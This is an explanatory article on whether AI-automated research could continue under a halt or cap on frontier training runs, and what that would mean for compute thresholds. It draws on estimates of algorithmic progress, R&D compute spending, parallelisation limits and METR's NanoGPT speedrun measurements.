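# Whether AI research could continue without new training runs, and what that would do to limits on training compute

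## What research without new training runs means

AI research without new training runs is research that continues while nobody trains a new frontier model, meaning a model at or near the best that anyone has built. It has become practical because AI systems now do part of the research themselves. They write code for experiments, monitor training runs, look for bugs and tune the software that delivers answers to customers. A laboratory gets this work by running a model, which does not change the model. A law or an agreement that stopped or capped training would therefore not prevent AI systems from doing research. People in the field disagree about how much those systems could still achieve. The answer matters for policy because the best-known legal limits on advanced AI are based on the amount of computing used in training.

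### Making and using a frontier model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Laboratories set the weights in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the network receives enormous quantities of text and code and predicts, at each point, the next token (a word or a piece of one). After each batch of predictions, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, which researchers call the loss. They measure the computation used in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. It estimates that training GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, took 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

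Post-training turns this predictor of text into something useful. The laboratory trains the network further on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a great many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the weights shift so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, owe much to this stage. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), went through the pre-training losses that OpenAI has published for its own models and found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. On that reading nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning, with GPT-4.5, a larger model, as the exception. Pre-training began to improve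 again with GPT-5.3. (The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI admits that it measured the loss on only a small amount of text.)

Inference is running a trained model. The network takes an input and produces a token, the software appends that token to the input, and the cycle repeats. The weights don't change. Answering a customer's question is inference, and so is the overnight work of an agent on a broken training script. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning also goes into running the model, to produce attempts, but it counts as training because the weights change afterwards.

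A model's performance can improve without any change to its weights. The software around the model, called its scaffold, can give it tools, store notes for it or divide a task among several copies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes a setting that runs four agents in parallel by default. With this setting, the company's then flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.9% on a test of command-line work, up from 88.8% with the same weights.

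### Where a laboratory's computing goes

The cost quoted for a frontier model is usually that of the final training run, which produces the weights a company releases or uses. Epoch AI estimates that final runs made up roughly 10% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development (R&D) in 2024. The estimate starts from press reports of figures OpenAI had shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years, so Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and put research at $2 billion. It then combined training and research into a $5 billion total, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates the two. It put the final runs for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the video model Sora Turbo and the other models of the period at about $500 million. These totals are approximate, and the investor documents date from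 September 2024, so they rely on projections for the last quarter.

Data from one company in one year is weak evidence of a pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, tested the pattern on two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed their R&D compute spending. To estimate the cost of the final run for each model the companies had released, Denain and Wu divided an estimate of the run's FLOP by the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplied the result by an hourly rent of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip.

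| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on the cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo family lowers the share to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the research spending on Hailuo. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail and need debugging, than during a final run tuned to keep the hardware busy.

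Even so, all three companies spent most of their R&D budgets on experiments at various sizes, unreleased models, basic research, and synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train another. A rule that banned only final runs would leave that computing unrestricted.

These shares date from when the industry was smaller. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Research inference, which means running AI systems that do AI research, hardly mattered in 2024 but has also grown very fast. In July 2026 OpenAI stated that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

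OpenAI gave no absolute share, which makes the figure hard to use. No share can exceed 100%, so this one started at 1% or less, but a rise from 0.01% to 1% would fit the statement as well as a rise from 0.5% to 50%. OpenAI also said its internal agentic tokens grew about 22-fold over the same months. This seems odd, because the share of a growing total should rise more slowly than the use itself. Larger models, which need more computing per token, might explain some of the gap, as might faster growth among researchers than among other staff. According to a separate OpenAI page, median use in the Research department in June 2026 was 56 times its November 2025 level, against 13 times in Legal. OpenAI adds that such adoption figures do not by themselves measure research progress.

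The rise continued after July. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), agents in the research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday by mid-August, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), puts the October median at $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile at $23,000. Both reports value this use at the prices outside customers pay, which are probably higher than its cost to OpenAI. The news site Infobae, in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), gives another figure from the November report: 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the May level. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months,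 the median answer was 30% of their team's compute.

Running AI researchers need not take up most of a laboratory's computing. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company which has largely automated its research would use only 5–10% of its computing to run the AI researchers, against 35% for their experiments and 20% for synthetic data. No measurement exists to check this forecast against, but it shows why it matters so much how any rule about training treats experiments.

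### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better methods or better data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency, *A*, as the inverse of that compute requirement. If a capability took 10^25 FLOP in one year and takes 10^24 in a later one, *A* has grown tenfold. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by *A*, so a run of 10^25 FLOP with the newer methods is equivalent to one of 10^26 FLOP with the older ones. The paper's simplest measure is the training time needed to match the pre-training loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Algorithmic progress cut that time 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year.

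Other estimates run from well below that to far above it. For years, people quoted a figure from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, which found that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, a fall of a little under 3x a year. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho (2026) gives a higher best guess of around 10x a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, and warns that this guess could easily change. In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting frontier AI development, published a figure of up to 60x a year for what it calls catch-up progress.

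Part of the disagreement is about what counts as algorithmic progress. A tenfold gain each year would compound to about a million-fold over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and Ho points out that their algorithms do not look nearly different enough to explain that. He thinks better data may account for most of it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) goes further in separating the sources of progress.

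*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 total less than 10x, or about 30% a year. This excludes the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. The essay checks its estimate against nanochat, a small open model that cost $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. That 600-fold saving could be split into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from tuning the code to the machines and 8x from better data. The split is a plausibility argument, and the essay's author says they have no experience training language models.

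Catch-up progress is the speed at which followers can reproduce, with little compute, an ability that someone has already reached. A follower knows that the goal is reachable, picks up hints about how the leader got there, and can use distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another. Ho cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation continues at scale. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude. Progress can therefore be 60x for followers and 3x or 10x for the field as a whole. The catch-up rate helps predict how soon an existing ability will become available below a legal limit, but it is much less useful for predicting how soon a new ability will appear.

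The data are also poor. Companies seldom disclose training compute, and benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, so researchers fit trends to a handful of models. Ho found that published estimates for pre-training range from 1.1x to 300x a year, error bars included. One of his papers assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption alone could make the true growth rate as much as nine times slower than the paper's. Some methods also save more compute in larger runs, so part of the measured progress may come from bigger runs. All these rates describe years in which laboratories kept training ever larger models, so they don't measure what would happen if the training stopped.

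### Why policy counts computing

Compute-based control means governing AI through the computing power it needs. A compute threshold attaches legal duties to models whose training took more than a set number of FLOP. Limits on chips, such as export controls, restrict who can buy the hardware. A training halt would stop the training of new frontier models but allow existing ones to keep running.

Computing appeals to policymakers because they can measure it. Ideas and data are easy to copy and hard to count, but a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Anyone who knows the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run can work out the FLOP. The supply of chips is also concentrated: Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. Their use is less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI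 used about 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half, so monitoring only those five would miss a lot of hardware.

### Three cases

A better training method has no effect on any model until someone uses it to train one. If an agent worked out a data mix that would halve the cost of pre-training, it would have produced notes and code, but every model in service would keep the same weights and perform as before. An improvement to the software that runs models, by contrast, takes effect as soon as engineers install it. What AI researchers could achieve under a restriction therefore depends on exactly which training it forbids.

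In the strictest case, nobody updates any weights and only inference continues. A laboratory could still make its models cheaper to run. OpenAI's *How GPT-5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the company's production kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chips. Together with the model's other kernel work, this cut the cost of serving by 20%. If the saving is all chip time, the same hardware can do a quarter more work, some of which can be research. OpenAI notes that the rewriting succeeded partly because the company had trained GPT-5.6 to write good kernels. Without further training, that skill could improve only through better scaffolds or letting the model run for longer.

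With small experiments only, laboratories may run small training experiments but may not train a new frontier model. They could test a new optimiser or data mix on small networks and save the findings for later. This would build up an overhang of methods not yet used in a large run, which would raise capability at once when such a run became legal. Some findings would be useful sooner. OpenAI speeds up GPT-5.6 with a small draft model that proposes several tokens at a time for the large one to verify. GPT-5.6 Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's architecture, then launched and monitored its training, and the efficiency of token generation rose by more than 15%. Whoever writes such a rule would have to decide whether to allow training like this, since the draft model is not a frontier model but its weights go into a product.

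Training below the threshold leaves the most room for research, because laboratories can keep training and releasing new models that use less compute than the legal limit. GPT-5 shows that a new model need not use more training compute than its predecessor. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Edelman, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an exception to OpenAI's usual practice of using about 100 times more training compute for each generation; the company had focused on post-training a smaller model. Algorithmic progress also increases what laboratories can achieve within the limit each year. If the cap did not slow that progress, then after two years a run at a limit of 10^26 FLOP would match one that used 9 × 10^26 FLOP with the original methods, assuming progress of 3x a year, or 10^28 FLOP at 10x a year.

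A small natural experiment at OpenAI suggests that most of the computing power would move to other models. On 7 August 2026 the company restricted work on its unreleased model Astra for security reasons. OpenAI reports that in the following week, in the reinforcement-learning workloads it analysed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures cover only one week at one company, and OpenAI did not sort the other models by any legal threshold.

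## The main views and where they disagree

When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, most of the freed chips went to other models. A halt covering every frontier model would rule out training a substitute, and a laboratory with idle chips would probably use many of them for inference. People who study AI progress disagree about how much research those chips would support. Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies how the transition to advanced AI might go, expect AI systems to keep improving training methods, so that a limit on training would lose its effect. Several researchers at Epoch AI and MIT FutureTech think the supply of chips would still determine the pace of progress. MIRI's governance team expects progress to continue more slowly, which would make a limit useful for a while.

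Views also vary within these organisations. Forethought has also published an argument that a cap on training would work better than people had thought, and the Epoch AI economist who wrote its main study of limits on parallel research still expects automation to bring a technological explosion.

### Research that continues without large runs

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, treats the central issue as an empirical question about how many times software doubles when the total amount of research thinking doubles. Software here means the quality of AI methods, which researchers usually measure by algorithmic efficiency. The number of doublings is the return to research, written *r*. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and better methods let a laboratory run proportionally more of them on the same chips. Progress then accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the workforce grows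 faster than ideas become harder to find, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the fullest recent case that AI progress could accelerate. Their co-authors include Davidson, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They concentrate on software because a laboratory can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips need years of manufacturing and construction. They also argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth of their present researchers, so automation, which in effect adds a great many researchers, should speed it up. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a company that lost nine tenths of its staff would keep its most valuable projects,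 while one that gained staff would start less valuable ones. AI systems already do some research and development with people supervising only from a high level. Anthropic reports that the share of its R&D work done this way rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

Suppose a law freezes the training of new frontier models but lets a laboratory run its existing models and small training experiments. Some of the existing models, working as agents, read the records of past experiments and propose changes, such as a new rule for how far the optimiser moves the weights at each step. Others write the code for each change and check that it runs. The agents test each change by training small networks with and without it, at several sizes, to see whether the gain grows or shrinks with network size. Then they compare the results with a well-tuned version of the old method, repeat the promising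 runs to rule out luck, and extrapolate to the large run that the law forbids. They record successes and failures in a shared log, which they use to make the next round of proposals.

No step in this cycle needs a new frontier model. After a year, the overhang might include a tested recipe for doing a large training run much more cheaply. The recipe would be a few files of text and code, easy to copy to a country where the law did not apply.

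A ban on all training would break the cycle because the laboratory could not test the new optimiser. If the law allowed training below a threshold, the laboratory could use each improved method to train a better model, which could then do the next round of research.

A cluster that performs 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, or about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP a second, could run about 580,000 agents at once. This assumes a model that uses 200 billion of its weights per token, at two operations a weight, and so needs 4 × 10^11 FLOP for each token. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second then needs 2 × 10^13 FLOP a second.

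Inference often uses chips less efficiently than training does. A chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every new token it generates, and it spends much of its time waiting unless it serves many requests at once. It can process the tokens of a prompt together, so processing a prompt is more efficient than generating a response, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models the two separately. If inference gets only a tenth as much arithmetic out of the chips, the cluster runs 58,000 agents.

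| | Chips used as well as in training | Chips used a tenth as well |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens a second | 29 million | 2.9 million |
| Agents, at 50 tokens a second | 580,000 | 58,000 |
| Researcher-days of work in a day, at 500,000 tokens each | 5 million | 500,000 |

Anthropic's figure from September 2026 was about 30,000 agents at a time on its main internal platform. A single cluster moved from training to inference would run about twice that many in the poor case and 19 times as many in the good case. The comparison is loose because an agent waiting for a test to finish counts as running but writes nothing.

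The bottom row of the table uses a conversion from Chan and colleagues. They equate a human researcher's working day with 500,000 tokens, the average that models wrote in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. OpenAI can generate around 10^13 tokens a day, which gives a workforce of about 20 million, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which estimated 7 million workers and counted only tasks that AI systems can already do. Chan and colleagues instead estimate the workforce that would exist if AI systems did research at expert level and cost no more to run than today's. They acknowledge that today's systems fall short of that level. GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced staff can finish in hours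 or days.

Chan and colleagues estimate how fast an AI research workforce could speed up software progress, using an equation from the economics of innovation, *dA/dt* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ. Here *A* is software quality, *E* is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of software is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Averaging Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of *A* takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

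This rests on central estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide, and in two of the three areas they extend below 1. Chan and colleagues also give a reason to think *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Compute and research effort grew together in the past, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have depended on larger runs. But *r* could also be higher than estimated, because most estimates leave out post-training and better scaffolds, and a more capable researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. The calculation also assumes full automation and ignores shortages of compute and data. *Rebooting the Singularity*, which Davidson co-wrote, defends the general idea against philosophical critics.

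If 580,000 agents made the compute needed for a given ability fall much faster, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would soon permit models that legislators had meant to prevent. Chan and colleagues' proposals include closer oversight of data centres that do automated research, ways to pause particular research workloads, and limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period. A government could apply all of these without knowing the size of any training run.

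### Chips as the limit on progress

The same cluster also illustrates the case for scepticism. It performs 10^24 FLOP a day. If the laboratory reserves a tenth of that for training experiments, it can run 10,000 small tests a day at 10^19 FLOP each. The rest of the cluster would support about 520,000 agents in the good case, so each agent would get one test every 52 days. If the laboratory instead split the cluster evenly between agents and experiments, each agent would get a small test about every six days. But if a convincing test took 10^22 FLOP, the agents would share only 50 tests a day, and adding more agents would mostly lengthen the wait for tests.

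Much depends on whether experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow. Citing an analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if this is the case. More efficient algorithms don't remove the problem, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier runs in the same proportion. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence as mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small networks, and further research might improve these extrapolations.

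Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech add that most of the measured progress in pre-training came from a few scale-dependent methods, which give larger gains in larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that, if that is right, past progress would have been very roughly half as fast with training runs held at a fixed size. A cap on the size of runs would then stay effective for longer than earlier estimates implied, and there would be less need to restrict research. A plan that let runs grow while trying to restrict research would fare worse, because larger runs make it obvious which methods are better, even to people who implement them badly.

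Forethought cautions that the evidence concerns pre-training loss, and that nobody has a comparable measurement for reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. Scale-dependence could even make a later explosion more likely. If larger runs open up new kinds of improvement, automated researchers with a fixed but very large amount of compute might find many that are unknown today.

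People who agree that compute matters still disagree about how much. Anthropic has estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress through staff productivity would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a claim that staff would have to work about 40 times faster, and disputes it. Its author guesses that 5 times faster would be enough, and he understands the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, to imply about 8. If progress rises as a fixed power of labour speed, the exponents for 40, 5 and 8 are 0.19, 0.43 and 0.33. A hundredfold increase in labour speed would then make progress 2.4 times faster if the 40 figure is right and about 7 times faster if the 5 figure is.

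### Epoch AI's study of parallel research

Extra researchers may also be hard to use in parallel. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) contrasts production with research. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output, but a research organisation that doubles its inputs may not double its useful discoveries, because a second copy of the same discovery is almost worthless. More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

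Standard growth models, including the equation above, allow for some of this, since doubling the researchers need not double the speed. But the models assume that every further doubling raises the speed by the same proportion, so enough researchers could make technology advance arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

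Trammell's model adds another input, parallelization technology, which is anything that helps people or machines divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results, such as Anthropic's agent teams. Effective research input is the smaller of raw research effort and the amount of effort that current parallelization technology can absorb. Research can raise this ceiling. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past. If so, historical data contain little information about the ceiling, and AI research could reach it for the first time because of automation.

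In the model, the outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it increase indefinitely. Historical evidence could still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs in this model, if it showed that algorithm quality had grown more slowly than research inputs. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates suggest that it grew faster, which leaves the question open.

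The result of Chan and colleagues' equation depends heavily on how fast such a ceiling rises. Suppose the ceiling binds from the start and grows as *A*^*p*. The growth rate of software is then proportional to *A*^(1.40*p* − 1.01). With *p* = 1 this is the original result, a tenfold acceleration in about 17 months. With *p* = 0.9 it takes about 26 months. At *p* = 0.72 progress does not accelerate, and below that it slows down. Nobody has measured *p*, including Trammell, whose study is theoretical.

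He gives two reasons to expect a ceiling in AI research. First, experiments have serial depth, because each step of a training run starts from the weights that the previous step left. More chips allow more runs in parallel, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each run. Researchers can't avoid this by trying every possibility at once, because a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Second, a million agents are useful only if they coordinate, which means making different plans, learning from one another's results and spreading themselves sensibly over the promising directions.

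AI systems have advantages over humans in working together on research. New copies start with the same weights and context, and they can share code and logs without years of education. They presumably won't leave to found competitors, either. Trammell expects a large, though still finite, one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. Automation could also speed up research in other ways, such as by making each agent more intelligent. But copies of one model share the same biases, and in Trammell's view a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks fine-tuning and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while in use, should eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

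Those remedies mostly involve changing weights, which a strict ban on training would forbid. Getting agents to work together better may also require changing weights. Writing for Epoch AI in August 2025, Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain argued that multi-agent systems still relied largely on elaborate prompts, and that developers would later train agents to work together. Under such a ban, the laboratory would have to raise the ceiling with scaffolds alone.

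Chan and colleagues accept the general point in their supplementary material. They note that economists have tested these growth models at a few percent a year, and that the models imply infinite progress in finite time if labour is infinite, which can't be right. People who expect faster progress have two replies. First, a laboratory that can't coordinate more agents could run fewer agents at higher speed, since a single agent that thinks ten times as fast needs no coordination, though it would still have to wait for experiments. Second, a human field that expands quickly may have to recruit less able people, which would make large numbers look less useful than they are, whereas copies of a model don't get worse as their number grows.

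An experiment could settle part of this. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. The point where extra agents start duplicating work would show the ceiling for that problem, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that ceiling can move. Until someone has done this, the study is a good reason to distrust the 17-month figure but doesn't support any particular replacement.

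### Limits that buy time

MIRI's governance team agrees with Davidson that AI systems able to automate research would undermine control over training, and concludes that governments should act before such systems exist. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI if they later wanted to. He assumes rules based on an international agreement proposed by MIRI, under which states would ban training above a compute threshold and gather all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. Running existing models would remain legal, because Barnett does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. He defines that term to include models that could substantially help someone develop a dangerous successor.

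Algorithmic progress weakens such a regime in two ways. Once a dangerous model needs less compute than the threshold, governments must lower it. Later, the requirement may fall so far that someone could train the model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett cites estimates of progress from 3x to 60x a year, although the 60x figure is a catch-up rate. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10^26 FLOP and the limit is 10^24. The hundredfold gap would close in about 4.2 years at 3x a year, 2 years at 10x and a little over 13 months at 60x. Forethought's adjusted figure for progress at a fixed, small scale is a doubling about every 13 months, which would close the gap in about seven years. Even that rate depends mostly on the one-time switch to the Transformer.

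This is why Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. He would limit them to work that raises general capabilities or makes it easier to spread training over many small clusters. He admits that enforcement would be hard. One method is to track researchers and interview them regularly, which is at least conceivable because few people can advance the frontier.

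Interviews would achieve little if AI systems did the research. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress "through inference alone", and containing such models would be much harder than preventing their development. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few can run it. Deleting the model wouldn't reassure rival states, because the weights of the leading open models take up only about one terabyte and a state could never prove that it had kept no copy. Governments would have to monitor inference, including on small clusters.

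Barnett's position depends heavily on how capable existing models are. If they can already do enough research to bring a dangerous successor within reach, they are catastrophically dangerous by his own definition, and the permission to run them freely would have to be withdrawn. AI systems' share of the work at Anthropic rose from 1% to 26% in five months, which makes this a serious possibility, though that share doesn't measure how much the methods improve. If he is right that existing models are safe to run, a halt on training would also prevent better automated researchers, at least until scaffolds or inference scaling could produce them.

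### Four questions behind the disagreement

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and there is little evidence to settle it. In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill wrote for Epoch AI that the debate rested on shakier data and assumptions than most people realised, and they called for experiments. In January 2026, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged in *When AI Builds AI* that the existing evidence was insufficient for forecasting automated AI research. Four questions matter most.

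1. What have AI agents discovered about training methods so far? The counts of agents and researcher-days mean little unless the agents can find improvements that human researchers would value. If they mostly tune known methods, a freeze on large runs would leave them with less and less to do.

2. How much computing does it take to find and confirm a better method? If small tests are enough, research could continue under a ban on large runs. If only tests near the frontier are convincing, the same ban would slow the research as well, and Barnett's timetable would be too pessimistic.

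3. How far can a model improve without retraining? With no training at all, better scaffolds and longer runs are the only ways to get more capable researchers. MIRI's willingness to let existing models run assumes that these gains have a limit somewhere short of danger.

4. Does progress speed up when no successor is trained? In the model of Chan and colleagues, better methods produce more or better researchers. Under a halt, a more efficient way to train would do neither, and only savings in the cost of running existing models would enlarge the workforce. Estimates of *r* come from training efficiency, so they don't show whether those savings alone could sustain an acceleration.

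## What AI agents have discovered about training methods so far

AI agents have found ways to train language models faster. In the tests that outsiders can inspect, most of the gains are small, and nearly all come from tuning, better code or ideas that people had already published. But agents improved a lot during 2026, and they now do much of the daily research inside the laboratories. Researchers there still credit most of the important ideas to people.

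A training run can finish sooner because of a faster implementation, which does the same arithmetic in less time, or a better method, which needs less arithmetic. The difference matters for any law that limits training compute in FLOP. If an engineer rewrites a kernel so that a run takes nine days instead of ten, the run still uses the same number of operations, so it counts the same towards the limit. Only a better method lets developers achieve more within the limit, though faster code frees chips for more experiments.

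### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model (124 million weights) as fast as possible. Contestants train it from scratch on a fixed collection of web text, using eight H100 chips, until its loss on unseen text falls to 3.28. They may change the network's design, the optimiser, the settings and the low-level code, and each new record becomes the starting point for the next. A run took about 45 minutes when the contest began in May 2024. By March 2026, 77 records later, it took 1.43 minutes.

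A run that short uses at most about 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of a run at 10^26, so a rule that allowed small experiments would allow it. Small runs can still produce methods that are useful in large ones. The third record introduced a new optimiser, Muon, which was later used to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

In April 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to help classify the ideas behind all 77 records by depth and origin. Depth ranged from shallow through moderate and deep to breakthrough. Imported ideas came straight from a paper or software library, adapted ideas needed significant changes, and invented ideas arose in the contest. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times. Multiplied together, these speedups account for roughly the whole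 31-fold gain. Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster, and deeper ideas added a further factor of only about 1.5. Most of the progress therefore didn't require much originality, which ought to suit agents. But the easy imports came early, and inventions have since become more common, rising from one of the first 20 records to a third of those since January 2025.

Four records list an AI agent as a contributor:

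- Hiverge's agent improved the way the chips share the work and adjusted some of the network's connections.
- Locus, from the company Intology, merged the steps of the loss calculation into one kernel.
- Aster, from Aster Lab, made a kernel's use of memory more efficient.
- Station, from Dualverse AI, raised the lowest learning rate and began training on shorter stretches of text. It also discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

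Locus and Aster sped up the implementation, Station mostly changed the method, and Hiverge's agent did both. METR rated all four contributions shallow to moderate in depth and classed their ideas as imported or adapted. It warned against reading much into this, because a random handful of recent human records would look about the same. Each of the four has a human co-author. Every record involves training runs, and nobody has disclosed how far people directed the agents, how many attempts failed or how much computing the work took.

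### What agents and people achieve for the same money

In July 2026, METR addressed the missing costs with a measure it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would make the same improvement on a given problem. An agent achieves more than a person below that budget and less above it. The measure assumes that an agent runs out of useful ideas sooner than a person does. An agent that beat people at every budget would have no horizon.

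METR first estimated how much human progress had cost. It interviewed two contributors who hold 25 of the records between them. They recalled spending about 142 hours on six records, for a combined gain of 9.8%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, then raised those estimates because the ones for those six were too low. Its final figure was about 16 hours for each 1% gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This is probably too low, because it leaves out about 500 hours that one of the two contributors spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas.

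METR then had six models try to improve on record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each could run training experiments on 32 H100 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the chips. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were statistical noise and vanished when METR timed the code again. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The newer models' gains grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of the budget added a similar small amount. Claude Opus 4.8 ended about 1.5% faster than the record and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. At METR's price, a person with $10,000 would have gained about 4%.

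The horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Chips accounted for 70–90% of the agents' costs, partly because METR gave them constant access to more hardware than they could use well. The two human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR expects a more economical set-up would cut the agents' costs but not raise their best speed by much.

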